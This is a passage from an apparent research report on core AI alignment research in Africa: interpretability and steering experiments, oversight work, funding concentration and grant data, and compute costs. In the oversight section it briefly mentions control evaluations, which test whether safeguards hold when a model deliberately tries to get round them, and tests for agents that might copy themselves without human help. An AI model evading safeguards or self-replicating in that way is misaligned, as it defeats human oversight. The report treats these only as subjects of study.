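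The second part was about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal state while it writes. Said and Shock built a direction for each of four countries from 200 pairs of English sentences. Each pair had one sentence about the country and one about a Western counterpart. They added a scaled copy of the direction at layer 24, then gave Gemma 40 unfinished sentences that named none of the four countries. One was about the nickname of "this country's" national football team. Without steering, Gemma named Australia's Socceroos. With each of the four directions in turn, it named the Super Eagles of Nigeria, the Black Stars of Ghana, the Harambee Stars of Kenya and Bafana Bafana of South Africa.

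| Direction added | Responses about that country, by either scorer | Same, with random directions | Responses about that country, by both scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 89% | 8% | 62% |
| South Africa | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Ghana | 71% | 4% | 44% |
| Kenya | 68% | 5% | 54% |

The two scorers were a list of telltale words and Gemini 3 Pro, which could see the word list's result. The rates are somewhat inflated because Said and Shock picked the best steering strength for each country using the same prompts they scored. The directions were not always specific to one country. At a lower strength, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content about as often as Ghanaian content. But the gap between the country directions and the random ones is far too large to be an artifact of scoring. The experiment did not compare steering with simply asking the model to write about Ghana, so it doesn't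 show whether steering works better.

This is close to what alignment researchers do elsewhere. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used a single direction to study how models refuse requests. Said and Shock used the technique for cultural content, so a strict reader might put the paper outside the core. I would include it because it examines what a large, recent model computes and tests whether changing that computation changes the model's behaviour. The project cost about $1,000 in computing.

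There are signs of other interpretability work in Cape Town. On Manifund, a co-founder of AI Safety Cape Town has described a master's project, supervised by Shock, on the inner workings of models that learn by trial and error. Brendon Chikavanga gave a short talk called "Steering a Language Model by Editing a Single Thought" at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025). The search found no paper by Chikavanga on the subject, so the talk is evidence of activity but not yet of output. Jesse Heyninck, also at the University of Cape Town, works on explainable AI and reliability, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *Shaping the future of explainable AI earns researcher NRF P-rating* (2025). This work is closer to interpretability in the older, looser sense.

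### Scalable oversight and control

The closest thing to African-led scalable oversight is a paper on factored cognition that Equiano said in 2023 it was about to submit. In factored cognition, people or models answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. This bears on oversight because a person may be able to check each small step even if they can't check the whole answer. Kgomo later reported papers at NeurIPS and other conferences without naming them, so the work may have appeared, but the search did not find it.

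There is even less work on control. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) describes control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still work when a model deliberately tries to get round them, but it does so as part of a survey of existing kinds of evaluation rather than as an experiment of its own.

Both areas are small everywhere, so these blanks are weaker evidence about Africa than they seem. At sub-Saharan Africa's usual rate of 1.3%, we would expect about two of the 164 oversight papers and 0.1 of the nine control papers in the three-conference count to include an author from the region. By chance alone, oversight would have no such papers about 12% of the time, and control would nearly always have none. We would expect even fewer African-led papers. Interpretability is a better test of whether there is a gap, because at the same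 rate eight or nine of its 657 papers would have an author from the region.

### Evaluations and other nearby work

The most technical paper outside the core is *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Safety researchers want to know whether an AI agent could carry out long, dangerous tasks on its own, but realistic tests are expensive to build and run. Brown and colleagues guessed that success at long tasks depends on simpler abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They designed small, automatically generated tests of these abilities and checked whether the scores predicted how well agents did on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing faults in real software.

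One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others were above 0.8. Another test took about ten steps but tracked the results of many evaluations that take hundreds. If this held up, developers could get an early warning of dangerous abilities from much shorter tests. I would not put much weight on the 0.95 yet. Newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so two tests can correlate strongly without measuring related abilities, and the highest of several correlations is usually an overestimate. Brown and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report large error bars on the predictions.

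It is also unclear whether the paper is African-led, though researchers in Cape Town clearly had a large part in the work. The funding application on Manifund lists Hyams as lead author, but the conference page lists Samuel Brown first and Hyams third of four, without affiliations. Jaco Du Toit, the second author, has spoken at an AI Safety South Africa event about similar tests for agents that might copy themselves and adapt without human help.

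*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions. The researchers worry that people who hand over more and more choices to AI could lose control of their future, individually and together. This worry is close to the concerns behind alignment research, but the paper measures how assistants treat their users. The "scalable evaluation" in its subtitle is different from scalable oversight as this report uses the term.

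Ireri and colleagues address a different problem. Western teams design most safety evaluations and may miss dangers that arise in African conditions. They define a severe risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the yearly output of most African countries, so a national disaster could fall below it. The paper proposes ways to find such risks when expertise, money and internet access are scarce.

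Its conclusion about misalignment is more relevant to the core. Ireri and colleagues think that African deployments are more likely to reveal failures that could happen anywhere than to create new kinds of misalignment. A model may behave badly in Africa because conditions there differ from those in its training, but the underlying fault would be the same as the one researchers study in London or Berkeley. If Ireri and colleagues are right, working in Africa helps researchers find failures but makes little difference to research on their causes.

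Several other projects concern safety in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) ranks 58 languages by whether they have enough text, model support, government policy and speakers to include in a safety benchmark, and puts the rest of Africa's 2,000 or so languages in the lowest group. On a set of general tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81% in English and 67% in African languages. General ability is an uncertain guide to safety, because a model with a poor score might be unable to follow a dangerous request in Wolof, or unable to recognise it as dangerous. *AfriGuard* (2026) deals with refusals directly and cites two other 2026 benchmarks, UbuntuGuard and TukaBench. All three fall under misuse and robustness.

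Some of these bylines are awkward to classify.

| Work | First author's institution | Last author's institution | African-led? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aduah and Meyer | African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | University of Cape Town | Yes |
| Said and Shock | African Institute for Mathematical Sciences and University of Cape Town | University of Cape Town | Yes |
| Ireri and colleagues | ILINA and the African Hub | African Hub and University of Cape Town | Yes |
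| Sturgeon and colleagues | Apart Research and AI Safety Cape Town | American institutions | Yes, by first author |
| Azime and colleagues | Masakhane and Saarland University, Germany | Masakhane and institutions in Canada | Depends on Masakhane |
| Brown and colleagues | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear |

Masakhane is a grassroots network of people who work on African languages, and it has no single location. Counting it as an African institution gives a much larger total for safety in general, but the core total is two either way.

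### How many people, and where

Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the people doing such work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and that most of them do it alongside other jobs. A commenter replied with a list of groups, including ILINA, the African Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance. Oladimeji, who had known of some but not all of them, answered that "the ecosystem is more alive than it appears from the outside". On this view, the problem is that the wider safety community doesn't see the work.

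More than ten people have worked on safety in the broad sense. ILINA's evaluation paper alone has nine authors, and the Cape Town evaluators bring the total past ten. The number who work on safety full time might still be ten or fewer, but author lists don't show this. In core alignment research, the two interpretability papers have four authors, and Chikavanga and the master's student bring the total to six.

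The commenter's groups work mainly on governance and evaluations, so making them better known would hardly change the core figure. Core work may also be hard to find because researchers present it as part of other fields. Aduah and Meyer present theirs as research on natural language processing, and Said and Shock place theirs among studies of multilingual models and culture. A search limited to safety organisations and forums would have missed both. African computer science and linguistics departments may have produced more papers like these, written by people who may not think of themselves as safety researchers. One place to look is the Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Posters* (2026), a list from a large African machine-learning gathering with a category open to researchers across the continent. Somebody would have to pick out the relevant posters, since the list also includes other topics,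 such as flood warnings.

Most of the work the search found comes from South Africa and Kenya, and all of the core work comes from South Africa. Both interpretability papers come from the University of Cape Town and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The Policy Innovation Lab at nearby Stellenbosch University held a safety workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March 2026, but the lab itself works on governance and digital transformation. Kenya's contribution is ILINA's evaluation paper and technical fellows. The groups in Nigeria and Zambia have so far focused on training, audits and public reporting.

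The search found no core alignment research from North Africa or French-speaking Africa. Segun and colleagues name Morocco and Rwanda, along with Kenya, Ghana and South Africa, as the states with meaningful activity on AI safety, but they were looking at what governments do. The 2026 fellowship in Cape Town included someone from Sudan. Said and Shock's experiments cover Wolof, spoken mostly in Senegal, and Songhai, spoken mostly in Mali and Niger, so some interpretability research on the languages of French-speaking Africa exists, but it was done in Cape Town. The quickest way to find out whether the search missed work from these regions would be to search in French and Arabic, starting with university departments in Morocco, Tunisia, Egypt and Senegal.

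## Who pays for alignment research and where the money goes

Outside the AI companies, alignment research depends mainly on philanthropy, and most of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It distributes money mainly for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. Field-building is spending to bring people and organisations into a research field, for example through courses, fellowships and offices.

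### The main funders

The other funders are much smaller. These are the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | No |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | No |
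| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | No |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | $11m | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10m | Yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Yes |

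Together they gave about $566 million in 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's $409 million is higher than its own figure of $351 million because Manifund added up two whole funds from its grants database, which don't match the categories in the funder's total. The funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, 54% of it from Coefficient Giving. Both totals are slightly too high because some of these funders give to each other. Several entries are also guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of them.

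Only part of this money pays for core alignment research. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to the job advert *Technical AI Safety Grantmaker* (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the funder's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million. That is 7% of the $168 million. The core's share could be higher, because Transformer may have left out some interpretability work, but the headline total is still several times the budget for alignment research.

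Conference papers show the same concentration. In the three-conference classification, Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. (The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.) These counts miss some credits because the software searched only the first part of each acknowledgments section, but the omissions would have to affect the smaller funders far more than Open Philanthropy to change this pattern.

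Companies' spending on their own safety staff is a separate source of funding and is hard to estimate. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates safety teams' share of staff at five large developers, from under 1% at the lowest to under 5% at the highest. At a company with 5,000 employees, a 3% share would be 150 people. Assuming each cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $75 million before any computing. A few companies like that would together spend more on technical safety than Coefficient Giving did in 2024. An African researcher gets access to this money by taking a job at one of the companies, and the work is then counted under the country where the office is.

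Companies give much less to outsiders. OpenAI put £5.6 million into a British-led fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10 million. One round gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, including Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down.

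### How grants are found

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and so do Longview and Macroscopic, according to Manifund. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and its regional work is in Asia and Europe. The six funders in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total.

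That 8% understates what outsiders can apply for. Coefficient Giving invites applications for training programmes, events and other field-building work. In September 2026 it also opened a call for founders of new safety organisations, with grants starting at $200,000. But the typical grant from the largest funders still starts with staff looking for someone to support.

Grantmakers tend to look for grantees first among their contacts. Manifund gives some of its money through regrantors, who each have a budget and decide alone how to spend it. It encourages them to seek out projects, for example by asking friends or colleagues for leads. This is a quick way to find good work, and a friend's opinion of a researcher is often better evidence than an application form. But many funders and researchers share the same few buildings, as Transformer reported, so a regrantor in Berkeley is likely to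 hear about a promising student there long before hearing about one in Cape Town.

An early grant can also lead to much larger ones. In August 2023 four regrantors and staff gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. The Equiano Institute's 2023 appeal on Manifund raised less than 2% of Timaeus's starting sum. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the two groups also had different research plans and founders.

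The biggest grants go to people with a track record. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped establish control as a research area, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. A record in another subject can be enough. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, to set up an institute.

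A few programmes exclude African institutions outright. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has a $5 million safety fund for applicants based in the United States or Britain. AI Forge, run by two American government agencies, offers awards of about $1.5 million to American universities. Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing for safety and security research in Britain. The cash programmes are small beside the $1.85 billion, so these formal limits explain much less of the gap than grantmakers' habit of funding people they already know.

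Small groups without a suitable legal status often also pay a fee to a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that receives and manages their grants. The 2026 fellowship in Cape Town set aside 8% of its budget for this fee, according to its application on Manifund. Losing $8,000 from a $100,000 grant is a nuisance, but small groups in London and San Francisco use fiscal sponsors too, so the fee can't explain much of the difference between them and groups in Cape Town.

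### What happened in a worldwide open call

An open call should help African researchers if they mainly lack contacts. Open Philanthropy ran one in 2022 and gave $16.6 million to alignment projects. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists interpretability grants to people at Princeton, Stanford, the University of Toronto and the Technion in Israel, among others.

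The Alignment Project is a larger and more recent test. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60. With new partners, the fund had grown to £27 million.

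The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects are in eight countries but doesn't name the countries. Recipients' announcements identify three. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects in the United States, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen has a grant that will pay for five researchers in Germany, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects in Canada. Britain is very probably a fourth. The AI Security Institute publishes a full list of awardees, which would show whether any of the other countries is African.

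If none of the successful applicants is African, that would be fairly weak evidence of bias against African applicants. About 7.5% of applications succeeded. If 1.3% of all applications had come from sub-Saharan Africa, matching its share of AI publications, there would have been about ten, and with average odds all ten would fail 46% of the time. It would take about 40 failures in a row to make average odds an implausible explanation.

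The other countries are more informative as a group. Suppose the eight winning countries also sent the most applications, and the other 34 sent only two each. With average odds, about five of the 34 would have won something, but none did. Unless nearly all of them sent only one application, their applicants probably did worse than average. This could be because their proposals were weaker or because reviewers preferred familiar institutions.

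The rules also favoured established teams. Reviewers scored each team's expertise, experience and track record, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. They had one week after the first-stage deadline to make decisions, so they might have favoured teams they knew, although there is no direct evidence that they did. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an expert from the Institute. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so newcomers rejected at the first stage had little to learn from.

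According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Jonathan Shock could therefore have led a proposal from the University of Cape Town, but the rule excluded most doctoral students and all volunteers, including Equiano's. The Institute also checked organisations' financial viability and normally paid them monthly in arrears. With the minimum grant of £50,000 spread over a year, a group would have to cover about £4,200 of costs before each payment, which AI Safety South Africa could probably manage but a reading group in Nigeria probably couldn't.

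The grants also excluded training, because the Institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already. That is reasonable for a research fund, but most African safety organisations mainly do training.

The call was international, but some of the money was for research in a single country. Brooks reports that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that joined the coalition, is funding four projects in Canada at up to $165,000 a year each. The coalition also includes public bodies from Britain and Australia, but no African government or funder. An applicant in Nairobi could apply, but had no national partner with money set aside for Kenyan research.

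The British government said in February 2026 that a second round of funding would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What African safety groups have received

The grants and appeals in this table were for African safety groups or people working in Africa.

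| Recipient | Source of money | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Sturgeon, South Africa | Long-Term Future Fund | $12,000 | January 2023 |
| Equiano Institute | Donors on Manifund | $2,450 of $120,000 sought | From 2023 |
| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | By about September 2025 |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | 2025 |
| Cape Town fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | By about September 2025 |
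| Cape Town fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 pledged | By about September 2025 |
| AI Safety East Africa | Donors on Manifund | $0 of $5,000 sought | January 2026 |
| Feranmi Williams, Nigeria | Donors on Manifund | $0 of $8,000 sought | January 2026 |

Excluding the pledge, the total is about $295,000 over nearly three years. The list omits ILINA. It also omits the African Hub, whose British and Canadian government funding pays for broader work, and it probably misses other grants. Manifund's *Trace* (2026), a database of more than 4,900 safety grants, would be a good place to look for them. Its totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses, but most of its individual grant records come from the funders' own lists.

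AI Safety South Africa has done best at winning funding. The $117,000 was for general support and the $134,000 was for research on evaluations, according to its application on Manifund. It won the British award, which was not for core alignment research, in a competition run by the Challenge Fund. The fund selects grantees by application and requires regular reports against financial and other targets, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

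If the $117,000 came out of the 2025 budget, it was 0.03% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about 1.3% of AI publications, and the same share of this funding would have been $4.6 million. Ten more African grants of the same size would raise the share only to about 0.4%. However, 1.3% of the $12 million that Transformer counted for alignment and oversight in 2024 is only $156,000, and one grant to a good team could have made up the $39,000 difference.

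Around the same time, in March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave 14 times as much in general support to a similar organisation, a research centre called the London Initiative for Safe AI, which received $1,647,005 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). A larger grant is unsurprising, since London has far more safety researchers for such a centre to serve. But the difference is also self-reinforcing, because a centre with more money can attract more researchers, who then justify the next grant.

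Paying an African institution was not the obstacle. Open Philanthropy's *University of Cape Town* lists grants of $597,557 for work on a tuberculosis vaccine and $493,425 for geomagnetics research, each larger than everything in the table combined. The funder could evidently find a strong team in Cape Town and send it half a million dollars when the subject had an established group there.

Africa's tiny share does not seem to be limited to safety funding. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in equity in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of global AI funding (Kanife, 2025, *Only 0.03% of Global AI Funding Came to Africa in Q3*). The match with Coefficient Giving's 0.03% is a coincidence, and a few very large American deals dominate the global total for start-ups. Still, African groups seeking any kind of AI funding are competing for very little money.

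The smallest grant in the table, $12,000 to Benjamin Sturgeon, may have been among the most useful. It covered four months' salary for independent research and for organising reading groups, research projects and hackathons in South Africa, according to Longterm Wiki's *4 month salary for independent research and AIS field building*. Sturgeon later became the first author of *HumanAgencyBench* and strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, though this might have happened without the grant. Timaeus got similar early support on a larger scale.

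The two unsuccessful appeals are weaker evidence because each page showed nothing raised with 29 days still left. Mercy Kyalo, in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, asked for $5,000 after volunteers trained 40 people across East Africa in 2025. Feranmi Williams asked for $8,000 to study how small businesses in Nigeria use AI agents. Neither proposal was for core alignment research, and most small appeals fail wherever they come from. When the platform grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, 33 of 581 applications received money.

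### Development money

African researchers who work on AI can also seek money from foreign aid agencies and large foundations, which usually want evidence that AI is useful or fair. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact has £2.75 million ($3.7 million) for Africa and Asia, according to allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia*. Its partners include the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The alliance is part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to support impact evaluations, which measure whether a programme changed people's lives, for example by comparing test scores in schools with and without an AI tutor.

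In September 2024 the Gates Foundation committed $1,394,194 to a firm in Johannesburg to build a network of innovators and experts working on AI in the Global South (Gates Foundation, *Axum Earth South Africa PTY LTD*, 2024). The 11-month grant comes from the foundation's global health division. In July 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $1 million over three years for a cooperative of start-ups that offer services in African languages (Ford Foundation, *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, 2025).

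These three programmes total about $6.1 million, roughly 20 times the combined safety grants in the table, though some of the money is for Asia and other regions. None of them would obviously fund a study of how a model represents deception. A researcher could perhaps present interpretability as a way to improve language tools, much as Aduah and Meyer present theirs as language research, but reviewers would judge the proposal on whether the tools improved.

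The British government funds African AI research from two budgets with different aims. The foreign ministry pays for the use of AI in development, and the AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, pays for research on advanced systems. Development money can still help people enter alignment research, as the African Hub's planned teaching shows.

Google.org has also helped fund safety research directly. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a British agency in a call worth up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The Cape Town fellowship covers that subject and partners with the Cooperative AI Foundation, so a team there would have had a realistic chance of winning funding. The call closed in August, and the funders had not announced any awards by 1 November.

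### The funders' reasons

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund estimates that about 75 Coefficient Giving staff work on AI, including a share of operations staff, so a budget of $1 billion means about $13 million per person. At that rate, a grant of $117,000 would justify about two working days of one person's time. That might be enough to renew a grant to a familiar group, but it is very little time to check a group whose work the grantmaker has never read and whose referees the grantmaker doesn't know. Any new group faces this problem, wherever it is, but African groups have fewer people nearby who can vouch for them.

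Smaller funders partly fill this gap. Grantmaking.ai focuses on grants of $5,000 to $50,000 because its organisers think big funders can't serve that range (*We're building grantmaking.ai*). BlueDot Impact offers rapid grants of up to $20,000, with a 15-minute application and an average wait of five days. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these, worth $3.5 million in total. It also gives up to $200,000 to people who move into safety or biosecurity full time. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund has no geographic focus and accepts applications all year.

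When BlueDot Impact expanded its rapid grants, it invited applications from people in its community, mostly those who had taken or taught its courses. Two members of AI Safety South Africa's team have taught for BlueDot, so that community already extends to Cape Town. BlueDot publishes the names of many grantees, and someone could count how many of them work in Africa.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund delegates small decisions to about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. One such budget would have covered all the money in the table, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's pledge. If one of the 40 lived in Nairobi or Cape Town and knew the local groups, checking those groups would take much less work. Other funders could use the same arrangement without lowering their standards.

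Coefficient Giving's other main reason is urgency. Its managers think AI could transform the world within a few years, so they prefer teams that can use money now. An African group that first had to train its researchers might produce its best work too late to matter. On this view, $70 million for Redwood is a better bet than the same sum spread across many new groups, even if some of them would eventually do excellent work.

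But Coefficient Giving also says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that organisations need time to hire and grow. It expects other donors to bring much more money soon and wants groups to be ready to use it. Those are reasons to make some small grants early to new groups, in Africa or anywhere else with capable researchers. They support spending a few hundred thousand dollars a year on the two or three strongest teams, which would be about 0.03% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget. A large alignment institute would not be justified in a city with only a handful of people to staff it.

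## What the research costs in compute and who can get it

One of the most common explanations for the small amount of AI research in Africa is a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The shortage stops some projects in core alignment research but hardly affects others.

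"No compute" can mean three things. A researcher may be unable to afford GPU time. They may have the money but no seller, no way to pay or no reliable power. Or they may want to study a model that its developer keeps on private servers, in which case money won't help. These problems of price, supply and permission need different remedies.

### What projects cost

Price comparisons usually use Nvidia's H100 GPU. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $2.82 an hour, which the budgets below use. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour on 29 November 2026, according to its *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026).

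Memory largely determines which chip a project needs. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the largest model Aduah and Meyer probed, with 550 million parameters, needs about 1.1 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Gemma 4 31B, the model Said and Shock studied, needs 62 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80.

Running a model takes much less compute than training one. It requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Said and Shock's 1,628 sentences in 13 languages would come to roughly 850,000 tokens, or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, it would record the model's internal states in about three minutes. The project's $1,000 would rent an H100 for 355 hours, so most of the money presumably went on the steering experiments, on loading and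 reloading the model, and on runs that failed.

Sparse autoencoders cost more. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original state from them. Interpretability researchers use it because a feature often has one recognisable meaning, unlike most single neurons. The number of operations needed to train one is roughly

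2*NT* + 6*ST*

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* the number in the autoencoder and *T* the number of training tokens. The first term is the cost of running the model to produce internal states. The second is the cost of training the autoencoder on them, which takes about three times as many operations per parameter because the errors also have to be traced back through the network.

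For a model with 31 billion parameters and an internal state of 5,000 numbers, an autoencoder with a dictionary of 65,000 features has about 650 million parameters. Training it on four billion tokens takes 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, 94% of which are for running the model. At 30% of an H100's top speed, this takes 244 hours and costs about $690. A real project would train several autoencoders with different settings and discard some, so ten is a fairer basis for a budget. Researchers can sometimes skip this step because Google DeepMind has published ready-made autoencoders for earlier Gemma models.

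Researchers can run a scalable oversight experiment without GPUs of their own by paying a company to run its model and send back the text through an API. Suppose a team tests debate on 500 questions, with two copies of a model making three speeches each and a third copy judging. If the models read 44,000 tokens per question and write 35,000, including their hidden reasoning, they read 22 million tokens and write 17.5 million in one run. API prices vary a lot between models. At an assumed $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a run costs about $550, and ten runs with different models and comparison conditions cost about $5,500.

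The most important version of the experiment uses human judges, and paying them is a large part of the cost. A thousand 15-minute judgements at $15 an hour would add $3,750.

African doctoral stipends vary widely by country, so the table uses a round $10,000 a year for illustration. The grant is $20,000, the largest rapid grant BlueDot Impact offers.

| Project | Cost | Share of a $10,000 stipend | Share of a $20,000 grant |
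|---|---|---|---|
| Probing a model with 550 million parameters | Near $0 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Said and Shock's study of Gemma 4 31B | $1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Ten sparse autoencoders on a model of that size | $6,900 | 69% | 35% |
| Debate with model judges, ten runs | $5,500 | 55% | 28% |
| The same with human judges added | $9,250 | 93% | 46% |

No student could pay for the last three out of a stipend, but a small grant would cover any of them. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because they depend on how efficiently the code runs and how often the team has to start again.

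Costs rise sharply when a project has to retrain a large model, for example to find out whether debate makes a better training signal than ordinary human ratings. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with two to run the model, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a model with 31 billion parameters. That much memory requires a server with eight H100s, which rents for about $16,000 a month at $2.82 an hour per chip. Some methods train only a small add-on to the model and fit on one or two chips, but researchers can't use them to answer every question about full training.

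### The claim that only 5% have enough compute

Only about 5% of African AI practitioners have the compute they need, according to a much-repeated figure from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme. Tsado and Lee looked at compute usage among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions. About 1% had GPUs at their workplace, and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, usually with free credits or investors' money. The other 95% used laptops without GPUs or Google Colab, a service that offers limited GPU time for free.

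The analysis measured what people used, but it is often repeated as a claim about what they needed. Someone who enters a Zindi competition to learn the basics may need nothing more than Colab, but would still be among the 95%. Zindi's users are also not a random sample of African AI researchers. Many are students or hobbyists, and a doctoral student with access to a university cluster may never have joined. Tsado and Lee give no further details of the method. Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, an organisation that wants donors to pay for GPU clusters in Africa, so both had a reason to stress the shortage.

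Even among the 4%, according to Tsado and Lee, most could afford only about $1,000 a month, or two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That works out at about $17 an hour. Elsewhere in the post, they say $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour, which is close to what Amazon then charged for a server with eight A100s. They therefore seem to have used the price of a whole server, or half of one, as the price of a single chip. At late-2026 rates, $1,000 a month rents one H100, a faster chip, for almost 12 hours a day.

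A 2025 Brookings essay repeats the Zindi figures and adds that an A100 cost 22% of GDP per person in South Africa and 75% in Kenya. These can't be purchase prices, because 22% of South Africa's GDP per person is about $1,400, far less than the price of a new A100.

Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) give a better picture of research institutions in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. In March and April 2026 they asked universities, laboratories and research institutes to rate their own computing on a scale from 0 to 3. They received 118 responses from 28 countries and kept the 67 that were complete and consistent. The average rating was 1.20, or 40% of the maximum, and GPUs were among the weakest areas. The sample is small and came partly through the mailing lists of a science foundation whose contacts work mostly on health. Institutions with no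 interest in computing were also less likely to answer, which would make the average too high.

In Korir and colleagues' study, institutions reported import restrictions and slow purchasing as well as missing chips. A grant can end before a delayed purchase goes through. Institutions that did get GPUs often had nobody who knew how to run them. A university that bought an eight-GPU server for an alignment group would also need a systems administrator, cooling and backup power, so renting is nearly always the better choice for a group of three or four people.

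### What fellowships provide

Research fellowships, in which newcomers do a safety project under a mentor, show how much compute funders think a beginner can use. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute over four months. A fellowship in Singapore that ran from September to December 2026 offered up to $30,000 per project. AI Safety South Africa budgeted $20,500 per fellow for its early 2026 fellowship in Cape Town and set aside 2% of that, about $410, for compute, according to its application on Manifund.

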